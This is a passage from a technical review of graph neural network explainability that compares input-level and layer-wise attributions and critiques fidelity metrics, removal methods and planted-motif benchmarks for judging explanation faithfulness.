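The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0, so the two networks always give the same output. For inputs of 3 and 1, that output is 1. LRP, the method behind GNN-LRP, gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$ but 2 and −1 in $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The objection that scores can differ between networks with identical outputs also applies to GNN-LRP when someone adds up its walk scores to rank the input nodes.

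The axiom also provides a test for black-box explainers that use the number of layers. Adding a layer that passes on every vector unchanged raises $L$ by one but leaves the outputs the same. GraphSHAP-IQ then makes more queries and returns the same scores, because with a linear readout the additional interactions are all zero. SubgraphX draws its coalitions from a larger neighbourhood, so its scores can change even though the new layer does nothing. A layer limit therefore satisfies the axiom if it only skips calculations whose result is certain to be zero, but not if it changes the scores.

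This is a good argument against adjusting node scores to look more like message passing, but not against scoring layer edges, because the axiom only covers scores for inputs, and a message in layer 1 is not an input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't address the logic a network uses.

Their argument from random training also assumes that differences between equivalent networks are unimportant. This is reasonable if the network won't change. But if a developer removes the second layer, P outputs $(I + A)x$ and Q outputs $(I - A)x$. A difference that no user could detect before now affects every prediction that depends on neighbours.

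The axiom is also difficult to use as a practical test. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a study that compared the most important features across models trained from different random starting points. Such models usually agree only approximately, so if their explanations differ, the explanations may reflect irrelevant details of the implementation, or the models may compute different functions.

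### Portability and the needs of users

Another reason to ignore the layers is that the same explainer then works for many kinds of models, which Bui and colleagues give as an advantage of black-box methods. If a company replaces a three-layer GCN with a five-layer GIN, it can compare the two models' scores for the same atoms. But it has no natural way to compare their layer edges, since the GIN's fourth layer has no counterpart in the GCN.

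An explainer that runs on any model isn't necessarily accurate for every model. Myerson's component rule can be exact with an additive readout and badly wrong with a different readout. The explainer produces scores in both cases, so its user needs to know something about the architecture to decide whether to trust them.

Many people who ask for explanations also care mainly about the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. A specialist deciding a borderline case may want to know which lesions led to the grade. Knowing the order in which the layers combined the pixels would not help with that decision, so a functionally faithful explanation is enough.

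People may mistake input scores for an account of how the model reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Accurate node scores for P show which nodes affect the output, but they would mislead a reader who concluded from them that the network never used node 2 in computing the output at node 1.

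### Explanations as accounts of reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. By this standard, matching outputs isn't enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes "behavioural faithfulness", which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model, from "explanatory faithfulness", which requires its intermediate values to match the model's closely at every layer. On the three-node path, a step-by-step explanation of P has to give values near 5, 6 and 3 after layer 1, and an explanation of Q has to give values near 1, −2 and −1. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same definition.

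The most common tests of faithfulness conflict with this standard. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many of them rely on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. P and Q contradict the assumption if the order of the steps counts as part of the reasoning. An explainer that correctly reports how their layers differ would fail such a test, while one that can't detect the difference would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption as implicit in other researchers' work and don't defend it.

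*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes a weaker version. It accepts that two reasoning processes can give similar importance to the inputs while using completely different operations, but conjectures that the processes probably match if their importance scores stay similar across many difficult examples. P and Q would have identical scores on any number of examples, so more data wouldn't reveal the difference. Similar scores may be better evidence of a match when the networks were not designed to defeat such a test, but importance scores alone can't establish this.

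For this example, defenders of functional explanations can fairly reply that P and Q reason in the same way, since adding and then subtracting the neighbours' values could be as trivial a variation as multiplying 3 by 5 instead of 5 by 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would still count the networks as different because their intermediate values differ. But they also think a good explanation should compress what it explains into something people can understand. A complete list of P's values matches every layer but explains very little. The formula $(I - A^2)x$ is much shorter and predicts every output, but it contains neither network's first layer. Matching every layer can therefore conflict with being understandable, and a separate score for every layer doesn't guarantee that a reader understands the network better.

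Jacovi and Goldberg compare a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that the right measure depends on the situation. A purely functional standard also involves choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies criteria that use only a fixed model's responses to changed inputs, and shows that three of them can rank the same explanations differently.

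Research on GNNs often defines faithfulness in terms of a model's internal process but measures it from the model's inputs and outputs. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) want explanations to give a faithful picture of the model's decision-making process. Their metrics compare predictions on whole graphs with predictions on parts of them, so P and Q would get the same result for any chosen subgraph. Such a result can support a claim about which nodes matter, but not one about what happened in layer 1.

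### Debugging and hidden messages

Christiansen and colleagues also warn that unfaithful explanations can make debugging harder. Unlike SliceGX's explanations, scores for inputs don't show the layer where an error begins.

Queries can still show that something is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients, an implementation-invariant method, to a graph network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which is suspicious in a network that is supposed to take an atom's surroundings into account. The researchers had to examine the architecture to find the cause. The network didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed equally. Developers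 can usually inspect their own models, so the limits of black-box access matter less to them than to an outside auditor.

Messages that cancel out, as in the earlier two-node example, are a stronger reason to look at the layers, at least for a developer who plans to change the network. If they cancel only on some graphs, queries on other graphs can reveal that the output depends on the edge, but not which layers create that dependence.

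### Three separate demands

People who want an explanation to "respect the layers" may mean three different things. They may want it to respect the network's range, so that it doesn't attribute joint effects to message passing between nodes whose signals never meet. They may want it to respect the order of messages, so that it shows only routes a signal could have followed. Or they may want a score for each layer. The table shows what an explainer can do with different levels of access.

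| Demand | Queries only | Queries and the number of layers | Access to each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the range | Yes, with feature masking and an additive readout | Yes under the same conditions, with fewer queries | Yes |
| Respect the order of messages | No | Can rule out impossible routes | Can also identify the routes used |
| Give a score for each layer | No | Only in special cases | Yes |

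Bui and colleagues criticize their own index for letting all nodes in a connected component share information. This objection is mainly about range, or how far information travels through the graph. With an additive readout, queries are enough to answer it. With other readouts, distant nodes can jointly affect the output, so an explanation that removed those effects to respect the range could misrepresent the output.

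Meeting one demand doesn't guarantee meeting the others. FSX measures the effect of messages in each layer but then adds up the results, which discards their order. GraphMask keeps the layers separate, but its training goal doesn't require the messages it selects to form complete routes. For example, it could keep a message into node 2 in layer 1 but no message out of node 2 in layer 2. Walk-based methods preserve the order, but users have to add up the scores of many walks to score a single edge in one layer.

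An explainer that knows the number of layers $L$ but not the weights falls between these cases. It can draw the whole computation graph from the input graph and $L$, so it can list every possible walk and rule out routes that take more than $L$ steps. It usually can't tell how much each walk contributed, because several walks connect the same two nodes.

Nodes exactly $L$ hops apart are an exception. A signal between them has no spare layer in which to wait or make a detour, so it must follow a shortest path, crossing one edge in each layer. If there is only one shortest path, the explainer can identify the whole route. In P and Q, a signal from node 3 can reach the output at node 1 only by crossing edge 3-2 in layer 1 and edge 2-1 in layer 2. Changing node 3's feature from 1 to 0 raises that output from −1 to 0, so the walk contributes −1 in both networks. Node 2 is only one hop away, so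 its signal can either wait in layer 1 and cross in layer 2, or cross in layer 1 and wait in layer 2. These two walks contribute 2 and −2, and a query reveals only their sum, 0.

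## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Most of the experiments described so far evaluated explainers by fidelity, which measures how a prediction changes when part of the graph is removed. Fidelity tests can't distinguish networks P and Q, and their results, like an explainer's scores, depend on the method used to remove parts of the graph.

### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

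The usual test has two halves, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define for explanations that consist of a subgraph. Let $p_i(G_i)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label of graph $G_i$, and let $E_i$ be the explanation. Over $N$ graphs,

$$\text{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus E_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(E_i)\big].$$

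A high Fid<sub>+</sub> means that the prediction needs the explanation, and a low Fid<sub>−</sub> means that the explanation is enough by itself.

Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. The probability is 0.30 without the nitro group and 0.75 for the nitro group alone, so Fid<sub>+</sub> is 0.60 and Fid<sub>−</sub> is 0.15. Some papers report their difference, 0.45. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid<sub>+</sub> and 1 − Fid<sub>−</sub>, which is about 0.70 here.

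None of these numbers accounts for the size of the explanation. If an explainer returns the whole molecule, keeping only the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged, and removing it leaves no atoms or bonds to support the prediction. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the whole graph therefore gets the best possible scores, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

Faithfulness scores also need a baseline, such as the scores of random subgraphs of the same size. Christiansen and colleagues made this comparison for several self-explainable GNNs. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, ProtGNN's label probabilities hardly changed whether only the explanation or only a random subgraph remained, so its seemingly perfect result was not evidence that its explanations were faithful. On graphs with a planted house or ring, removing another network's explanations gave a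 Fid<sub>+</sub> of 0.01, while removing random subgraphs gave 0.50.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Fidelity has the same weakness as explainers that delete nodes, because it runs the model on fragments unlike its training graphs. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. If a GNN returns a low probability for a nitro group alone, the group may be insufficient for the prediction, or the network may respond unpredictably to such a small graph. Retraining the model on fragments would address this, but the test would then evaluate a different model.

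Zheng and colleagues instead make smaller changes. Their robust fidelity replaces the two altered graphs with random samples:

$$G \setminus E \;\rightarrow\; G \setminus S_{\alpha_1}(E), \qquad\quad E \;\rightarrow\; E \cup S_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus E)$$

$S_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability $\alpha$, and the test averages the drop in the model's predicted probability over many samples. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. For a graph with 30 edges and an explanation with 10, the altered graphs have 29 and 28 edges on average. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original measures. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the model receives only the original graph, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but gives every explanation a score of zero.

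The researchers checked the new measures on datasets with known motifs. They damaged the correct explanations by removing some edges and adding unrelated ones, then measured the rank correlation between the scores and the number of wrong edges. For Fid<sub>+</sub>, the ideal correlation is −1, because worse explanations should score lower.

| Network and dataset | Fid<sub>+</sub> | Robust Fid<sub>+</sub> |
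|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG (molecules) | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG (molecules) | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large for GCNs. In the last row, both measures rated the worse explanations as better. Zheng and colleagues think this may be because the GIN generalised poorly on that task.

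The researchers calculated these correlations separately for each share of added edges, because fidelity does not account for an explanation's size. The results therefore show that robust fidelity detects missing edges, but they do not show that it detects unnecessary ones.

Small removals also rarely test edges together. Suppose an explanation consists of two edges, and either one is enough to preserve the prediction. Fid<sub>+</sub> removes both and detects their importance, but robust Fid<sub>+</sub> removes both in only 1% of samples. Robust Fid<sub>+</sub> avoids unfamiliar inputs partly by losing information about joint effects, which are what the component rule and the layer limit differ on.

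Zheng and colleagues mention two other approaches from the same period. GInX-Eval removes parts of the graphs and fine-tunes the model on what remains. This keeps the altered graphs from falling outside the model's training distribution, but it also changes the model. OAR tests explanations by their robustness to adversarial changes.

### When the removal method decides the result

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show that the common faithfulness metrics all change either the explanation or the rest of the graph and measure the effect on the output. They differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect. For example, one sets the features outside the explanation to zero, Fid<sub>−</sub> also deletes the edges there, and robust Fid<sub>−</sub> deletes a random subset of those edges.

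An explanation with a perfect faithfulness score under one set of changes to the graph can provably have the worst possible score under another. This is because the metrics run the model on different graphs, and its outputs on one set of graphs may give no information about its outputs on another.

A faithfulness test that removes nodes can favour an explainer that removes them in the same way. Suppose a star graph has a centre with feature 0 and three outer nodes with feature 1. In each of two layers, the network adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own, and the readout sums the final values to give 18. An explainer has to choose the single most important node. Shapley values computed by deleting nodes rank the centre first because the centre relays signals between the outer nodes, while Shapley values computed by setting features to zero rank the outer nodes first because only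 they have nonzero features.

| Node chosen | Explainer that chooses it | Drop if the test deletes it | Drop if the test masks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Shapley values with deletion | 15 | 0 |
| Any outer node | Shapley values with masking | 8 | 6 |

Each explainer scores higher on the test that uses its own removal method. Neither result shows that one explainer describes the network better, because the two tests measure different things about it.

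Azzolin and colleagues also tested whether rankings change in practice. They trained three networks that select a subgraph and base their predictions on it. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the metric swapped the rest of the graph with that of another example and removed random edges. GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 when the metric only removed a fixed number of edges. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, which was up to 3 points, so the reversal may be due to chance, and the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

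They found a more specific problem with tests of necessity. Neither Fid<sub>+</sub> nor robust Fid<sub>+</sub> penalises an explanation for including edges beyond the network's reach. In their example, ten nodes form a line in which messages travel towards node 1, and a one-layer network makes a prediction for node 1. Only the edge from node 2 to node 1 can affect the prediction, so a perfect explanation contains just this edge, while a bad one contains all nine. Fid<sub>+</sub> deletes the entire explanation, so node 1 loses its only useful edge in both cases and the scores are the same. Robust Fid<sub>+</sub> deletes that edge with the same probability however many others the explanation contains.

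They solve this by deleting the same number of edges from every explanation. If the test deletes one edge, the perfect explanation always loses the edge that matters, while the bad one loses it only one time in nine. The problem would return if the number of deletions grew with the explanation, so they base that number on the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fid<sub>+</sub> rose only from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34.

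### Perfect scores that carry no information

Perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible goal, even with a better metric. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they turn different inputs into different outputs, and GINs can have this property by design. For injective GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation is the node's whole $L$-hop neighbourhood when the prediction is about one node, or the whole graph when the prediction is about a graph.

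An explanation of an injective network is not sufficient if it leaves out any part of the graph that can send messages to the output. This follows from the definitions, because changing the omitted part would change the network's output.

The strictly faithful explanation therefore doesn't depend on what the network learned. Two injective networks of equal depth, one that predicts fraud and one that predicts age, would have the same explanation for the same node. Keeping explanations inside the receptive field excludes anything that can't affect the prediction, but the whole field is a poor explanation.

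The theorem assumes that every change in the output matters, however small. It doesn't apply to a test that checks only whether the predicted label changes, and an explanation can be much smaller than the receptive field if small changes in the output are allowed. Azzolin and colleagues recommend looking for explanations that are faithful enough and still short.

The result also doesn't cover networks in which one part selects a subgraph and another uses it to make the prediction. In several popular designs, the readout pools the vectors of all nodes, so nodes outside the selected subgraph can still affect the output. Azzolin and colleagues changed the readout to pool only the selected nodes. On the datasets where a small explanation made sense, this improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four.

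### Layer-wise explanations in fidelity tests

Fixing the number of deletions lets a fidelity test penalise edges outside the receptive field, but the test still can't check the order of messages or the scores for each layer. In the earlier network whose messages cancel, a correct layer-wise explanation gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ a score of +3 in layer 1 and −3 in layer 2. Suppose a faulty explainer reverses the two signs. A fidelity test first has to turn each explanation into a set of input edges. Adding the edge's scores across layers gives 0 for both explanations, and adding their absolute values gives 6 for both, so either way the two explanations select the same edges and get the same fidelity.

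Deleting the edge doesn't change the output, so an explanation that includes it scores no higher than one that leaves it out. A high or low score for GraphMask or FlowX therefore isn't evidence of whether it describes the layers correctly.

### Planted motifs as ground truth

Many benchmarks plant a motif that determines the label and check whether the explainer finds it, instead of measuring fidelity. MAGE's best results come from tests of this kind. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) summarises a warning by Faber and colleagues from the same year that the planted pattern may not match what the GNN uses. When it doesn't, an explainer that correctly reports a shortcut scores worse than one that finds the planted pattern.

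A faithful explanation can easily differ from the expected one. In one dataset that Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) designed for *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, half of the graphs contain a 3×3 grid, and the expected explanation is the whole grid. The rest of each graph contains no squares, so a network can classify every graph correctly by detecting a single square. If it does, an explainer that returns one square is right about the network but misses more than half of the expected nodes.

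Another dataset has one to four star-shaped motifs in each graph, and the label depends on how many there are. The networks classified about 99% of these graphs correctly. When Longa and colleagues ran the networks on the stars alone, without the surrounding random graph, every network predicted "three or four stars", even for a single star. They conclude that the stars are not enough to describe what the networks use. However, isolated stars are unlike the training graphs, so this result could equally be an out-of-distribution effect.

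A third dataset labels graphs by whether they contain both a grid and a house or only one of them. Explanations that matched the motifs well tended to have high fidelity for graphs with both, but for graphs with only one, closer matches had lower fidelity. The networks had probably learned to recognise the combination and predict the other class whenever it was absent, in which case no single motif explains that prediction.

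Faber and colleagues proposed benchmarks in which the task determines which information a correct network needs. On one of them, the infection task, walk-based methods recovered most of the true paths. Longa and colleagues used a version with two-layer networks. If a person is three or more steps from any infection, the expected explanation contains every path of up to two steps that leads to that person, because the network has to check all of them for an infection. The task doesn't determine what each layer does with this information.

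### What the benchmark comparisons found

Agarwal and colleagues compared nine methods, including two random baselines, and derived limits on how unfaithful an explanation can be. They take a node $u$ and slightly altered copies of it, which form a set $K$. They then compare the model's predictions on the full neighbourhoods with those on only the parts that the explanation keeps:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma\, \frac{1 + |K|}{|K|}\, \|\Delta\|_2$$

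The function $t$ removes what the explanation marks as unimportant, and $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the node's vector. The constant $\gamma$ limits how much the network's weights and activation functions can amplify that change. The same explanation therefore has a weaker guarantee on a network with larger weights. On one credit dataset, ranking the explainers by their upper bounds gave a similar order to ranking them by measured unfaithfulness (a correlation of 0.72), although an upper bound doesn't determine which explainer is better.

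The measurements themselves varied widely between datasets. Lower values are better.

| Method | Loan defaults | Citations between papers |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.586 |
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 |
| GraphLIME (fits a simple model to node features) | 0.038 | 0.260 |

GraphMask, the only method in the study that scores each layer separately, ranked first of the nine methods on loan defaults and last on citations. These results are weak evidence about the value of layer-wise scores, because the study defines an explanation as one set of features and one set of edges, which can't differ by layer.

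Randomly chosen edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the datasets. The explainers may have been poor, but the test may also have been too easy. On the loan data, keeping a random quarter of a node's edges changed the prediction by only 0.02, which left little room for a good explainer to do better.

Longa and colleagues also varied the architecture, testing ten explainers on eight kinds of GNN. For whole-graph predictions, GCNs were the easiest to explain overall and GINs the hardest. Set2Set networks, which passed messages in the same way as the GCNs but pooled the final vectors with a recurrent neural network, were harder to explain overall than the GCNs. The researchers take this as a hint that linear pooling makes networks easier to explain. The hint is weak for two reasons. A perceptron followed the pooling step in both networks, so neither had an additive readout, and on the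 star dataset the explanations of Set2Set networks matched the motifs best. The study also converted all edge scores to node scores, which discards even more detail than a single edge mask.

Neither benchmark includes an explainer from the Myerson family, though Feng and colleagues' experiments on FSX include both GraphEXT and FlowX. But the two methods also differ in their removal procedures and search, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to how they treat the layers.

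In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) propose AIM, a more recent framework that covers more properties. Two of its ten metrics measure agreement with a known correct explanation, five concern explanations of single predictions, and three concern descriptions of the model as a whole. The five for single predictions cover sufficiency, necessity, consistency and robustness to small changes in nodes or edges. In their overview of earlier work, Proszewska and Siddharth mark the evaluations of SubgraphX and GStarX as not accounting for out-of-distribution effects.

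Proszewska and Siddharth also warn against comparing probability-based scores between models, because models differ in their decision boundaries and the scale of their outputs. So if a five-layer network has a lower Fid<sub>+</sub> than a two-layer one, its explanations may be worse, or its probabilities may respond less to changes in the input. AIM still treats an explanation of a single prediction as a subgraph of the input, so it doesn't test claims about layers. Its consistency metric could penalise correct layer-wise explanations if it compares retrained networks, whose layers may differ.

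### A test for the open question

One could directly test the mismatch that Bui and colleagues described by varying the network's depth and readout while keeping everything else the same. The table shows one possible design.

| Part of the test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One, two, three and five layers | Changes which nodes can share a receptive field |
| Readout | Sum with a linear layer, max pooling, and sum with a perceptron | Compares an additive readout with two that can combine distant nodes |
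| Task | Two chemical groups at distances below and above $2L$ hops | Makes long-range joint effects useful to the network |
| Graph size | Up to 15 nodes | Allows queries on all 32,768 coalitions |
| Removal method | The same for every explainer and for scoring, with separate runs for deletion and masking | Prevents an advantage from a matching removal method |
| Queries | The same number for every explainer | Separates accuracy from computing time |

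GINs would suit this test better than GCNs because GCNs scale messages by degree, which extends the limit to $2L + 2$ hops when the explainer deletes nodes. Every setting would need several training runs and a random explanation of the same size as a baseline.

Comparing four explainers would isolate the two rules in dispute. Two would use the Shapley-Taylor index and two would use the Myerson-Taylor index. With each index, one explainer would set the scores of pairs more than $2L$ hops apart to zero, and the other would not. All four would otherwise use the same code and search.

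One way to evaluate the indices is to check how closely the scores inside a coalition add up to the network's real output on it. This is fairer than comparing their results with exact Shapley-Taylor values, because the Shapley-Taylor index would win that comparison by definition. In the earlier one-layer example with signals at both ends of a five-node path, the network outputs 1 on the coalition of nodes 1 and 5. The Shapley-Taylor scores inside it add up to 1, the Myerson-Taylor scores to 0.1, and the scores from either index with the limit to 0.

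Exact Möbius interactions would then show how much of the output comes from nodes that share no receptive field, and whether the errors arise there. Results for connected and disconnected coalitions should be reported separately, because Myerson's rule changes only the disconnected ones. The additive readout provides a check. When nodes are removed by deletion and any constant bias is subtracted, both indices must have the same exact values, so any difference between their estimates must come from sampling.

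Layer-wise explanations need a second test inside the network. The tester would block one message in one layer and compare the change in output with the explanation's score for that message. A graph with 16 undirected edges has 96 messages in three layers, so this takes only 96 extra runs. Layerwise occlusion would get a perfect result because it performs the same operation, so the main result should come from blocking the 4,560 possible pairs of messages. Pairs of consecutive messages along a walk would also test methods such as FlowX and GNN-LRP. Replacing messages with an average instead of zero would show how much the results depend on how messages are blocked.

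Networks P and Q from the previous section would serve as a control. When explaining the output at node 1, a layer-wise method should give node 2's first message to node 1 scores of opposite sign in the two networks. If it gives the same score in both, it isn't describing the layers.

Trained networks with non-linear readouts would give the most informative results. If the limit of $2L$ hops increases the error for these networks, explainers shouldn't impose it on graph-level predictions. If the Myerson-Taylor index predicts the outputs on disconnected coalitions almost as well as the Shapley-Taylor index, even when the two chemical groups are far apart, sharing credit throughout a component does little harm in practice.
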